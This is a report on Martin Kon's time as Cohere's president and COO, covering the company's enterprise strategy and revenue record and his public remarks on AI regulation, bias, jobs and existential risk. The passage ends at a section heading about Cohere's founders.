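# Martin Kon at Cohere: his tenure as president and COO and his public remarks on AI risk

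## Kon's career and his dates at Cohere

Martin Kon was president and chief operating officer of Cohere, a Canadian artificial intelligence (AI) developer, from February 2023 to August 2025. He had previously run finance and strategy at YouTube, after more than twenty years as a management consultant. At Cohere he oversaw revenue and fundraising and often spoke for the company in public. People often attribute dismissals of AI's more speculative dangers to Kon, but the plainest ones came from two of Cohere's founders.

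Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and its headquarters are in Toronto. The company builds large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT also use LLMs, but Cohere specialises in enterprise AI, which is sold to companies and governments for their own work. A bank might use such a model to search its contracts or summarise long documents. Because many of these customers hold sensitive records, Cohere also offers private deployment, in which the model runs inside the customer's own cloud account or data centre so that the data need not go to Cohere. The company has grown a good deal since Kon stepped down. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that in October 2026 it was seeking C$7 billion from investors at a valuation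 of C$35.7 billion.

Arguments about the risks of AI depend heavily on which systems people have in mind. Near-term risks are harms from systems already in use, such as data leaks, false answers, bias and disinformation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and people who worry about this usually have AGI or something more capable in mind. A company that sells LLMs to banks and hospitals routinely faces the near-term risks, since it can lose a customer over a leak or a wrong answer.

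### Consulting and YouTube

Kon finished a commerce degree at McGill University in 1993, went through an executive development programme at the German engineering company Bosch, and earned an MBA at Queen's University in 1996. The Org's online profile, *Martin Kon*, gives these dates and the order of his later jobs.

| Years | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | Oliver Wyman | Associate, senior associate, then principal |
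| 2003–2015 | Oliver Wyman | Partner and co-head of the global communications, media and technology practice |
| 2015–2019 | Boston Consulting Group | Partner and managing director; senior partner in 2019 |
| 2019–2021 | YouTube | Vice president for global strategy, and from 2020 for business operations and analytics as well |
| 2021–2023 | YouTube | Chief financial officer |
| From 2023 | Cohere | President and chief operating officer |

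The Org's profile cites no sources, so its finer dates need some caution, but the main ones match press reports. Tubefilter's *YouTube CFO Martin Kon exits to join AI startup Cohere* (2022) gives the same years for his arrival at YouTube and his promotion to finance chief. The accounts differ slightly on his time at Oliver Wyman. BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team* describes him as a partner there for nearly twenty years, while The Org says he spent nineteen years at the firm and was a partner for the last twelve.

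At both consultancies he worked in the group that advised technology, media and telecommunications companies. He co-led that group at Oliver Wyman and headed the firm's New York office, according to *Martin Kon*, the speaker biography that MWC Barcelona, the mobile industry's annual trade fair, published for its March 2026 event. He had advised executives at large companies for two decades before he took an operating job at one.

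YouTube publicly called Kon its chief financial officer, but his formal title was business finance officer. *A.I. startup Cohere lands a top YouTube exec*, Kahn's column in *Fortune*, lists strategy, finance, business operations and commercial data analytics among his responsibilities. Kon reported to Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, and Ruth Porat, then chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet. YouTube's revenue was about $28 billion in 2021, the year he took over its finances. The MWC Barcelona biography gives $40 billion, but that figure is for 2023, and Kon left Google at the start of February that year.

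### The appointment and the start date

Cohere announced the hire on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The young company had strong ties to Google. Alumni of Google Brain, a Google research division, had founded it, and it trained its models in Google's data centres on AI chips that Google had designed. It had little commercial business. That week it released a model that could handle text in more than 100 languages, and Gomez, its chief executive, told Kahn that it was preparing products for writing, summarising and search. It was also researching retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them, usually with citations.

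Gomez told Kahn that Cohere wanted someone like Kon because its "major project" was "turning in a go-to-market direction", which meant packaging its models as products and finding buyers. Kon had helped bring new products to market at YouTube, and Gomez thought that experience would carry over. He compared the creators who make videos for YouTube to the software developers who would build on Cohere's models, since both companies need a community of outsiders to make their products worth having. In the statement that Tubefilter printed, Gomez also mentioned Kon's network of contacts and said Cohere aimed to become "the commercial leader of language AI".

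Kon gave a similar explanation for the move. He told Kahn that Google had the computing power to build large models but used much of its AI to improve its own products, which left room for a company that would supply other businesses.

Kon's move to Cohere was announced before he started work there, which has caused some confusion about when he joined. Tubefilter reported in December 2022 that he would leave Google on 1 February. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle*, written for the Canadian business newsroom The Logic, put his start at Cohere in February 2023, and BetaKit gives "early 2023". Saying he joined in 2022 therefore mistakes the announcement for the start. The exact day is less certain, because 1 February is the date he was due to leave Google, and the press reports give only the month or season of his arrival at Cohere.

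### What he did there

Kon was president and chief operating officer throughout his time at Cohere. According to Hemmadi, he oversaw revenue and fundraising, took part in meetings with important clients and investors, and was one of the company's public faces alongside the founders, representing it on business panels, at technology conferences and in meetings with policymakers.

Other accounts come from parties with an interest in the company, but they are consistent with this. Salesforce Ventures, which invested in Cohere, named him as the leader of the company's go-to-market team and pointed to his experience with large corporate customers. While he was in office, MaRS's *Martin Kon*, a biography for an AI conference at that Toronto innovation centre, described his work as bringing commercial products to market. The MWC Barcelona text makes the broadest claim, that he "built and led" Cohere's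 strategic, commercial, financial and operational functions. "Built" may be fair. Cohere had about 150 employees at the end of 2022, just before he arrived, and 400 two years later, according to Pasricha (2025), in *Cohere*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information. It also had no chief financial officer until the month he stepped down, so he may well have done much of the financial work.

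By April 2025 he sat on the board as well, where Pasricha listed him with all three founders.

None of these descriptions includes research. Cohere had a chief scientist, Phil Blunsom, and a chief technology officer, Saurabh Baji, while Sara Hooker ran Cohere Labs, its non-profit research arm. Kon spoke about AI risk as the executive responsible for selling the models and as someone who met policymakers on the company's behalf. His remarks are therefore good evidence of how Cohere wanted customers and governments to see the company, but weaker evidence of what its researchers believed about the technology.

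### The departure in August 2025

On 28 August 2025 Hemmadi reported that Kon was stepping down as president, a few weeks after Cohere raised US$500 million. He would keep his board seat and become a senior advisor. The company said he would also stay involved in daily operations, which is more than an advisory title usually implies. BetaKit obtained a statement that called him "a key member of the Cohere team". Cohere did not tell the site whether it had appointed a replacement.

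There are two accounts of how this came about. Josh Gartner, Cohere's head of communications, told Hemmadi that Kon had decided to step away after leading the company through three large fundraising rounds in two years. People with knowledge of the matter, whom The Logic granted anonymity because they weren't authorized to discuss it publicly, said Cohere had talked with investors about Kon possibly leaving. Both accounts can be true, because a company might consult its investors after an executive says he wants to leave, though it might also do so because it has begun to question his future. The Logic's report doesn't establish who raised the subject or when, and no public account gives a reason beyond Gartner's.

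Kon's was one of several changes at the top that summer:

- Joelle Pineau, formerly head of AI research at Meta, became Cohere's first chief AI officer, in charge of research and with a say in product development.
- Francois Chadwick became its first chief financial officer. He came from the accounting firm KPMG and had earlier been Uber's global head of tax and accounting.
- Blunsom moved up from chief scientist to chief technology officer after Baji left.
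- Hooker announced that she would leave Cohere Labs in September. Marzieh Fadaee succeeded her, as reported in BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*.

In a statement, PSP Investments, a Canadian pension investor that took part in the August round, described Patrick Pichette, a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia Capital, as an incoming Cohere director.

BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* reported that Cohere had announced the hiring of Pineau and Chadwick together with the new funding, so part of the reshuffle was under way before the news about Kon came out. Chadwick's arrival also gave finance, previously one of Kon's responsibilities, its own officer. The timing fits a planned handover and a less friendly reorganisation equally well, so it is poor evidence for either, particularly as the turnover extended to technical posts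 that had little to do with Kon's work.

### His roles since

Kon continued to represent Cohere after he gave up the presidency. In March 2026 he was on the programme for three sessions in Barcelona, all about AI agents or the use of AI in large companies. MWC Barcelona billed him as "President Emeritus & Strategic Advisor" and as a member of the board. By the time he stepped down, he was also advising the private equity firm KKR and the venture capital firm Akkadian Ventures.

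Kon can safely be called a director as of March 2026, but it is uncertain whether he still is one in December 2026. The March biography is the latest dated evidence for his seat, and event organisers don't always keep such texts up to date. Cohere has since agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and has sought a very large new investment, and either could change the board.

Cohere has since split Kon's former posts. When it signed the Aleph Alpha agreement on 16 September 2026, it announced that Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, would become chief operating officer once regulators approved the deal and it closed. Scheer is to oversee the company's global operating model and the growth of its organisation. That sounds more like internal management than Kon's work under the same title, which combined sales, fundraising and public speaking.

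The presidency is harder to trace. CEO Interviews, a website that collects executives' public appearances, lists Frosst as "Cofounder and President" for a session he gave in Toronto in May 2026. Two months later, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR published an interview, *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026), that introduced him only as a co-founder. That doesn't rule out a second title, since interviewers often leave one off. But an aggregator's label is weak evidence of a change in leadership, so without confirmation from Cohere it is safer to describe Frosst as a co-founder.

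## The enterprise strategy Kon presented, and its results

Kon presented Cohere as a supplier to large organisations, with no consumer business. When Cohere released Command R+, then its most powerful model, in April 2024, he said the company had no "cash-burning consumer chatbot" and never would, according to Bloomberg's *AI Unicorn Cohere Debuts New Business-Friendly Model* (2024). Cohere could therefore avoid the expense of a free chatbot, which costs its maker money every time someone uses it and usually relies on investors' money until enough users pay.

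He had given CNBC a longer version in March. He said many AI start-ups were building something like a Bugatti, which impresses people on a test drive but is little use to a technical service department that needs a fleet of Ford pickup trucks. "We make F-150s," he said. He meant that a somewhat weaker model can be the better purchase if it does the job and is cheaper to run. Command R+ fitted that description fairly well. It cost less than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but Bloomberg reported that it did not match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic across the board. Cohere said it was better at some business tasks, such as answering questions and summarising with citations.

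Kon also told CNBC that he had rarely seen a company succeed with consumers and businesses at once, "let alone a startup". This argument was weaker, because Google, his previous employer, sells to both, and his main competitors had already started to do the same. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot, previously a business product, to the public in July 2023, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise a month later.

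The other half of Kon's pitch was independence, mostly from big technology companies. Cohere's models were cloud-agnostic, meaning they could run on any major cloud provider's computers. In McKinsey's announcement of a partnership with Cohere, Kon said customers could also run them "on-premises", in their own data centres. In a joint interview with Kon for VentureBeat, Gomez said the commercial reason was that a customer that can switch clouds keeps its power to negotiate. Fortune (2024) reported that by April 2024 Cohere was describing its models as the only proprietary ones available on Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds.

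Kon made a similar claim about Cohere's investors, telling CNBC that the company had never accepted a conditional investment. Some other AI developers had taken money from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft on terms tied to the use of their chips or software. Kon said several investors had put equal amounts into Cohere's 2023 round so that it would not be "beholden to anyone". Only the investment agreements could confirm that there were no conditions. The US Federal Trade Commission did not name Cohere when it opened an inquiry into deals between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2024, which is consistent with his claim. But a company can depend on a supplier even if no contract requires it to. Nvidia was an investor, and Kon said in the same interview that Cohere was moving from Google's chips towards Nvidia's.

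His evidence that customers wanted all this came from sales conversations. In June 2023 he told VentureBeat that he had spoken to more than 100 senior executives since joining about five months earlier, and that many of them stressed data privacy and the ability to customise a model with their own data in their own secure systems. These conversations are weaker evidence than a survey, because executives who agree to meet a company known for privacy probably care about privacy more than most. Kon also didn't say how many of them went on to buy.

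### How private deployment works

Suppose a bank has several thousand confidential contracts with its suppliers, and one of its lawyers wants to know which suppliers may raise their prices next year.

With a developer's hosted service, the lawyer uploads some contracts, or the bank's software sends extracts from them along with the question. The text crosses the internet encrypted, but the developer's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The servers then send back the model's answer. Copies of the question and the extracts may stay in the developer's logs for as long as its agreement with the bank allows. The bank controls which of its staff may log in, but the developer decides when to change the model and whether to keep the service running. The bank also has to trust the developer's promises about stored data.

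In a private deployment, the bank runs the model itself. Combined with retrieval-augmented generation, the process might go like this:

1. The bank's software splits the contracts into short passages. A smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores the lists in a searchable index.
2. The lawyer asks the question. The system checks which contracts this lawyer may see and searches only those.
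3. The search returns the passages closest in meaning to the question, probably clauses about price reviews and inflation.
4. The software gives the model those passages together with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them.
5. The bank stores any record of the exchange on its own systems.

The contracts never go to the developer. They stay on a cloud provider's machines or in the bank's own data centre. The bank controls both its staff's access and the model itself. Gomez said at Davos that Cohere cannot see the data passing through its models or shut them off, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*. The size of the model matters because the customer has to arrange the hardware, and Cohere designed its Command A models to run on just two graphics processors.

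The answers can be wrong even if the contracts stay private. The search may miss an amendment filed separately, and the model will then give the old price terms with no sign of doubt. The model can also misread a clause, or cite a passage that doesn't support its answer. If the bank sets the permissions wrongly in step 2, a junior employee could get an answer drawn from a file about a secret merger. Citations help because the lawyer can open the clause and check it, but they don't show what the search missed. Gomez told VentureBeat that Cohere advised customers to build their own test sets and try each new version of a model before adopting it, and that some uses were not appropriate.

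Kon expected the money to come from this kind of system. He told CNBC that much of Cohere's growth came from search and retrieval, and that search would be "the real unlock" for companies.

### Funding, forecasts and revenue

Cohere is a private company, so most of its revenue figures come from leaks or its own statements. They are usually annualised, meaning that a recent month's revenue is multiplied by twelve. The main reports are from The Information, which obtained a 2023 investor presentation; Reuters, in Wang (2025), *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*; and BetaKit, in *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth*. Amounts are in US dollars unless marked C$.

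| Date | Funding or annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Raised $270 million at a valuation of $2.2 billion | CNBC |
| March 2024 | Revenue of $22 million | Bloomberg |
| Summer 2024 | Raised $500 million at $5.5 billion | BetaKit |
| February 2025 | Revenue of $70 million | The Information |
| May 2025 | Revenue of $100 million | One person familiar with the matter, to Wang |
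| August 2025 | Raised $500 million at $6.8 billion | BetaKit |
| End of 2025 | Revenue of about $240 million | Cohere's memo to investors, seen by CNBC |

In 2023 Cohere told investors to expect annualised revenue of $444.3 million by December 2024. In February 2025 the figure was $70 million, roughly 85 per cent below the forecast.

The shortfall in December itself was probably a little worse. According to the memo, revenue grew by more than 50 per cent a quarter throughout 2025. Growth at that rate multiplies revenue by about five over four quarters, so $240 million at the end of the year implies at most about $47 million at the start. Cohere said in May 2025 that monthly revenue had doubled since the beginning of the year, which implies a starting figure of about $50 million if the $100 million figure is right. By either estimate, the company had reached only about a ninth of its forecast.

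Kon oversaw revenue and fundraising when Cohere made that forecast, so he shares responsibility for it, though no published account names the person who drew it up. He was also too optimistic in public. In early 2024 he told CNBC that 2023 had been the year of the "proof of concept" and that 2024 was becoming the year of "deployment at scale". The 60 per cent growth in ten weeks that he described to Bloomberg that April was real, but it started from a very small base. Josh Gartner, speaking for Cohere, told The Information in 2025 that the expected surge had begun, "albeit slightly later than originally expected".

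Cohere's business picked up in Kon's last year. The company turned towards private deployments in the third quarter of 2024, and by May 2025 they made up about 85 per cent of its business, with profit margins of up to 80 per cent, the company told Wang. Kon had been making the case for privacy since 2023, so the shift brought the company closer to his pitch. Cohere then beat a later and more modest target of $200 million for 2025. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the $240 million as Cohere's revenue for the year, but that figure is the annual rate Cohere had reached by the end of 2025. Because revenue was growing so fast, Cohere probably took in about half that during the year.

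Kon's biography for MWC Barcelona puts Cohere's revenue at "over $150 million". At the growth rate in the memo, Cohere would have passed that level around September 2025, shortly after he stepped down. The figure is a fair measure of Cohere's revenue when he left, but it was probably out of date when he spoke in March 2026.

Much of that revenue may have come from very few buyers. Dina reported Cohere's claim that its customer count had risen twentyfold in a year, to 300, by autumn 2026. That implies about 15 customers a year earlier, worth perhaps $10 million a year each, unless the company changed how it counts them. Cohere also said that recurring revenue had grown by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026. From a base of around $160 million, this would bring recurring revenue to about $425 million, close to the level Cohere had told investors to expect by the end of 2024.

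Fundraising under Kon succeeded much sooner than sales did. Cohere's $5.5 billion valuation in summer 2024 was more than a hundred times its annualised revenue at the time, and its August 2025 valuation was around fifty times. Muppidi and Pau, in *AI Startup Cohere Projects $200 Million Revenue Pace as New Funding Nears*, called it one of the richest valuations in the industry relative to revenue. In October 2025, Gomez said he was aiming for profitability by 2029, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*.

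### Canadian customers and Aleph Alpha

Almost none of Cohere's early business came from Canada. "Canadian companies don't even call us," Kon said on 15 February 2024 at the Empire Club, a Toronto speakers' forum (Hemmadi, 2024, *Cohere’s Martin Kon wants corporate Canada to pick up the phone*). He said Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom, Verizon and Vodafone had all shown interest in Cohere's technology, but no Canadian carrier had. Cohere listed San Francisco alongside Toronto on its press releases because Canadians took it more seriously that way, which Kon called "so sad".

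He contrasted this with Europe, where governments and large companies had backed national champions, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral AI in France. He urged Canada's public and private sectors to adopt Canadian technology. Mara Lederman of Signal 1, a Toronto company that makes AI tools for monitoring patients, said on the same panel that her firm also found it easier to sell in the United States. She blamed Canadian caution and weaker financial incentives to improve care. So the problem wasn't limited to Cohere, although Kon, as its sales chief, had a commercial interest in raising it.

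Royal Bank of Canada was testing North, Cohere's workplace assistant, by May 2025, and Bell Canada and TD Bank later became clients too. The federal government committed C$240 million in December 2024 towards a data centre for Cohere.

Aleph Alpha was a poor example of what national backing can do. Its 2023 revenue was less than €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, and it later stopped developing frontier models, the most capable kind, and turned to software that fits AI into a customer's systems. In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to combine, and they signed the agreement five months later.

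Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) cites a source familiar with the deal who said that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The combined company is to keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with more than 1,000 employees. Press reports valued it at about $20 billion. When they signed, the companies expected to close the deal by the end of the year. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that owns Lidl and holds shares in Aleph Alpha, pledged €500 million and is to supply computing power through its cloud business, StackIT. Cohere's lead investor will therefore also sell it computing power, an arrangement Kon had been proud to avoid.

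### The case for independence in 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls on 12 June and that the models returned on 1 July. BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* reported that Cohere said it received a "huge number" of enquiries afterwards, but the article gave no figure. In an interview recorded before the order, Frosst argued that nobody could build on technology from one country that might shut off access.

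The episode strongly supports private deployment. A bank that used those models through Anthropic's service lost them for almost three weeks, but a model on the bank's own servers would have kept running. The episode gives weaker support for buying from a Canadian company in particular, because what protects the customer is holding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which any developer can provide. Cohere itself has released Command A+ as a free download, according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*.

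The supplier's nationality matters more for future versions and for support. Even there, Cohere can't promise full independence, because Gomez's description of the company allowed for one outside dependency, chips, and Nvidia is American. Kon had warned customers about a different risk, being tied to a single technology company. In his interviews with CNBC and VentureBeat, he did not raise the danger that a foreign government might switch a model off.

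Kon's phrase "no conditions" no longer described Cohere after its October 2026 funding round. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion, and Cohere made commitments in return. Dina reported that Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and will invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) reported that venture capitalists were still asking what milestones the company must meet and how much control the government would get. The deal doesn't show that Kon was wrong in March 2024 about the money Cohere had taken by then, but it gives foreign customers worried about political control a reason to ask about the Canadian government's influence as well as the US government's.

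The money is also meant for a different sort of product, frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*. In 2024 Kon told CNBC that Cohere did not need to raise billions to run a free consumer service. Cohere still has no such service, but it is now raising billions, which suggests that its leaders no longer think less advanced models are enough.

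Competition is the most likely reason, since Cohere's rivals sell to the same companies with stronger models and far more money. Victor, Mascarenhas and Muppidi described Cohere's business in early 2025 as tiny next to theirs, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, nearly forty times the valuation Cohere was seeking that October. OPM Wire, a blog critical of the company, argues that Cohere's models are not at the frontier and that Canada's most technically capable firms, such as Shopify, don't use them, though it offers no usage data for Shopify. Still, a bank that mainly wants the best answers and accepts a large developer's contractual promises about its data has little reason to choose Cohere. Kon's strategy depended on enough buyers rejecting those promises, and far fewer did in 2024 than Cohere had told its investors to expect.

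## What Kon himself said about AI risk and regulation

Kon discussed AI's dangers at any length only when an interviewer or moderator raised them. He accepted that AI needs some rules but warned Canada against heavy regulation, and he named bias and misinformation as risks to take seriously. The interviews and accounts of his talks reviewed for this report include no statement from him on when AGI might arrive or whether AI could cause human extinction.

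### Guardrails and good leaders

His earliest remarks are from an interview with the Canadian magazine Maclean's (2023) for its March issue, given in his first week back in Toronto. The interviewer brought up Bill C-27, a federal bill on privacy and AI, and said some people thought regulation might frighten founders. Kon replied that AI "certainly needs to have reasonable guardrails", but that lawmakers should also think about its economic and social value to Canada. He warned that a company could easily make its American subsidiary the parent and become an American company.

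The government had introduced the bill in June 2022. Its AI section, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results. The maximum fine would have been C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so when Kon gave the interview, Cohere couldn't have known whether the law would cover its models. The bill lapsed without passing when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

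Kon didn't say which of these duties he would have kept, so "reasonable" could mean almost anything from a light version of the bill to most of its provisions.

The magazine also asked whether the speed of AI development ever scared him. He said it didn't, as long as "the right people with the right values" were thinking seriously about it and sometimes lying awake over it. He meant Cohere's founders, whom he called good people who would do the right thing without government pressure or fear of bad publicity. He hoped governments would ask such people for help.

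Good leaders matter, because no law can foresee every use of a new technology. But outsiders have no way to check a founder's values, and successors don't have to share them. By the autumn of 2025, Kon had given up the presidency, and Cohere had a new technology chief and a new head of its research arm. Good leaders also face financial pressure. Cohere fell far short of the 2024 revenue it had forecast to investors, and a company in that position has a reason to accept customers or uses it might otherwise refuse. There is no evidence that Cohere did so, but a customer or regulator would need more than the founders' good character to be sure.

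Kon did point to something firmer. When the interviewer asked how to stop language AI from becoming a free-for-all like cryptocurrency, he cited a best-practices statement that Cohere's founders had helped to write with two competitors, OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The three companies published it in June 2022. It called on developers to:

- forbid harmful uses such as fraud and spam, and enforce the ban with tools such as filters and monitoring;
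- test models for harmful behaviour, reduce it, and document known weaknesses;
- share what they learn about safety and misuse.

Anyone can compare a company's visible conduct with a public statement like this, but the commitments were voluntary, with no outside inspector and no penalty for breaking them. They covered misuse and faulty output but not the possibility that people might lose control of a much more capable system.

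### The survey of chief executives

In June 2023 VentureBeat told Kon about a survey in which some 42 per cent of chief executives believed AI could lead to human extinction within ten years, and asked whether he heard this from people at companies. "I've never heard that," he said. He said the executives he met were concerned about bias and about problems Gomez had just mentioned, such as false information. He added that Sara Hooker's research group at Cohere, with its network of hundreds of outside researchers, concentrated on the risks of systems already in use.

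The survey came from that month's Yale CEO Summit, an invitation-only event run by the professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld. Egan reported for CNN that 119 chief executives took part, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, and that 42 per cent said AI has the potential to destroy humanity five to ten years from now. Fortune (2023) broke that figure down into 34 per cent (about 40 people) who said it could happen within a decade and 8 per cent (about 10 people) who said within as little as five years.

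Futurism reported that the other 58 per cent said they were "not worried". It also reported that 42 per cent thought the danger was overblown. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 per cent were not worried but did not call the danger overblown. Many of the executives may not have had very firm views.

The survey doesn't show how likely these executives thought it was that AI would destroy humanity, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly agree that it "has the potential" to do so. The executives also weren't a random sample of business leaders. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), writing a week after the summit, put attendance at 200 chief executives, so roughly 60 per cent of them answered. Sonnenfeld had told Egan that the results were "pretty dark and alarming", but in the article he and Tian complained of "paralyzing societal alarmism" as well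 as commercial hype.

In his reply, Kon reported what customers had told him. He didn't estimate the danger or say that the worried executives were wrong, and his reply doesn't contradict the survey. He had spoken to more than 100 senior executives by then, and if they had resembled the Yale group, about 40 of them would have thought AI could destroy humanity. Chance can't explain why he never heard that view. His contacts may have been less worried than the Yale group, but it is at least as likely that the subject doesn't come up when a company is buying software. A chief executive who fears for humanity still wants to know where the supplier will keep the company's data, and choosing one supplier over another does little to reduce the risk of extinction.

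There are some grounds for reading Kon's answer as a dismissal. He adopted Gomez's list of concerns, cited Cohere's research priorities in support, and didn't suggest that extinction deserved more attention. It is fair to say that he shared the company's focus on near-term risks. But he didn't call extinction impossible or the fear of it foolish, and as the president in charge of sales, he would have had an obvious reason to keep quiet if he privately agreed with the 42 per cent.

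### Regulation by industry

Kon's fullest remarks on regulation are in the Empire Club of Canada's *Charting Canada's AI Future* (2024), the transcript of the February 2024 panel where he complained that Canadian companies didn't call. The moderator was Jordan Jacobs, whose venture capital firm, Radical Ventures, had invested in Cohere. Near the end, Jacobs read out the audience's worries, including lost jobs, malicious use, existential risk, bias in hiring and election misinformation, and asked the panel whether AI needed top-down regulation.

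But Jacobs asked Kon a narrower and friendlier question: could Canada overregulate and push companies like Cohere away? "A hundred percent," Kon said. If the rules on copyright, deployment or risk became onerous, "we just move to the US, unfortunately." He was fairly optimistic that this wouldn't happen, because he found the Canadian government open-minded and ministers were working with their American and British counterparts. Neither Kon nor the other three panellists, whom Jacobs had asked more directly, said anything about existential risk.

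The warning about leaving was stronger than the one he had given Maclean's, and it was partly credible. A foreign company normally has to follow local rules on what it sells locally, so moving the head office would not have freed Cohere from Canadian law on its Canadian sales. But Kon said on the same panel that 99.9 per cent of its revenue came from abroad, so those sales were very small. The threat was less credible because 40 per cent of Cohere's staff were in Canada and, he said, the founders had wanted to build the company near the University of Toronto's researchers. The threat was never tested because Bill C-27 lapsed.

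Kon wanted what he called a sectoral approach, in which each industry's existing regulators also oversee its use of AI. A drug regulator would judge a medical tool and a banking regulator would judge a lending model, with no AI "czar" above them. The other panellists had said much the same. The case for it is that specialist regulators know what a dangerous mistake looks like in their own field and already have staff and legal powers.

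A sectoral approach works less well for a general-purpose model. If a hospital, a bank and a school all use the same flawed model, three regulators may each find part of the problem, but perhaps none of them has authority over the company that trained it. Some dangers, such as a model that helps criminals or one that its developer can't control, aren't specific to any industry. Kon didn't discuss this gap. A sectoral approach would suit Cohere commercially, because many of the duties would fall on the bank or hospital using the model.

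Kon had less patience with people who asked whether society should allow AI or slow it down. He said "the horse is out of the barn" and that the task was to harness it while thinking hard about risks such as bias and misinformation. He was right that companies had already adopted AI and were unlikely to give it up, but a government can still restrict the training or release of more powerful systems without touching existing ones. It can also act after release, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

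The one specific rule he proposed was to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the model's work before it takes effect. He suggested that a chatbot should not prescribe drugs but could gather information for a pharmacist, who then decides, and that the same should apply to loans. This protects against a single bad answer, provided the person has the time and knowledge to disagree. An officer who must approve 200 loans a day may just accept what the model recommends.

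Moments earlier, Kon had called humans "the most biased decision-makers ever" and said research had found much less bias in AI loan decisions than in human ones, though he named no study. If that is right, giving the loan officer the last word could also put some of the bias back. Mara Lederman, the health-technology executive on the panel, offered a better reason to prefer AI, which is that a hospital or bank can audit the machine's decisions afterwards. Records of both the model's recommendation and the officer's decision would show which was introducing the bias, but Kon did not go into that detail.

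He also wanted the government to buy AI, and hoped Canada would have useful services to show when it took over the G7 presidency in 2025. His example was renewing an Ontario health card, for which he had waited five hours. He argued that people would come to trust AI once it had made their lives easier. He may well be right about trust, but a smooth renewal service is not evidence that AI is safe in a hospital, and Cohere stood to gain from the government contracts.

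### Jobs

Kon was consistently optimistic about jobs. He told Maclean's that spreadsheets and word processors had not put bankers or writers out of work, and he assured the interviewer that journalists had nothing to worry about. He said AI would take over the lower-level parts of a job and leave people the rest. As an example of a task people would want a machine to do, he chose banking apps, and said he never thought, "The teller's been replaced by a robot!" He meant that customers don't mind, but tellers might, which makes this an odd example for someone arguing that technology leaves jobs intact.

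He gave a better example at the Empire Club of Canada. Doctors spend three and a half hours a day typing notes, he said, and Oracle's Larry Ellison believed that a system using Cohere's technology could cut this to 20 minutes. Doctors could spend the time saved seeing patients, or sleeping. The 20 minutes was Ellison's hope for a product he was selling, but the reasoning is sound for medicine, where patients are waiting and any time saved is put to good use. In a call centre that receives the same number of calls each day, however, halving the time each call takes would let the centre manage with about half the staff. Kon called AI the biggest opportunity for job creation in 30 years but did not forecast how many jobs it would create or remove.

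In late 2025, after stepping down as president, Kon said at the MWC25 Doha trade event that AI helps less productive workers relatively more than productive ones, according to TahawulTech's *Businesses should beware ‘generic’ AI, says expert*. That would narrow the gap between new and experienced employees, which could open skilled work to more people or reduce what employers are willing to pay for experience. The article quotes him only on the benefits.

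### Later talks

The rest of the Doha talk was about business. Kon said most of the hype had gone to consumer tools, and that companies would not transform themselves by "plopping" consumer chatbots into their offices. He was criticising the choice of product, and in the same talk he called AI the biggest change in how people and computers interact in 30 years. Quoting his complaint about hype as scepticism about AI's power or dangers would misrepresent it.

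That March, Kon shared the programme of a keynote session in Barcelona with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted AGI by 2029. TeckNexus, a technology news site, summarised Kon's contribution in one sentence, saying that businesses should look past the hype and ground AI in real value. The site's preview of the session also raised the possibility of AI escaping human control, but in its own words, and it named Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, not Kon, as the people giving warnings.

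In March 2026, MWC Barcelona listed Kon for a session called "Building the Autonomous AI Ecosystem". Autonomous systems raise questions of human control much more directly than a search tool does, so if Kon has spoken publicly about losing control of AI, that session is a likely place.

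## What Cohere's founders and safety documents say about AI risk

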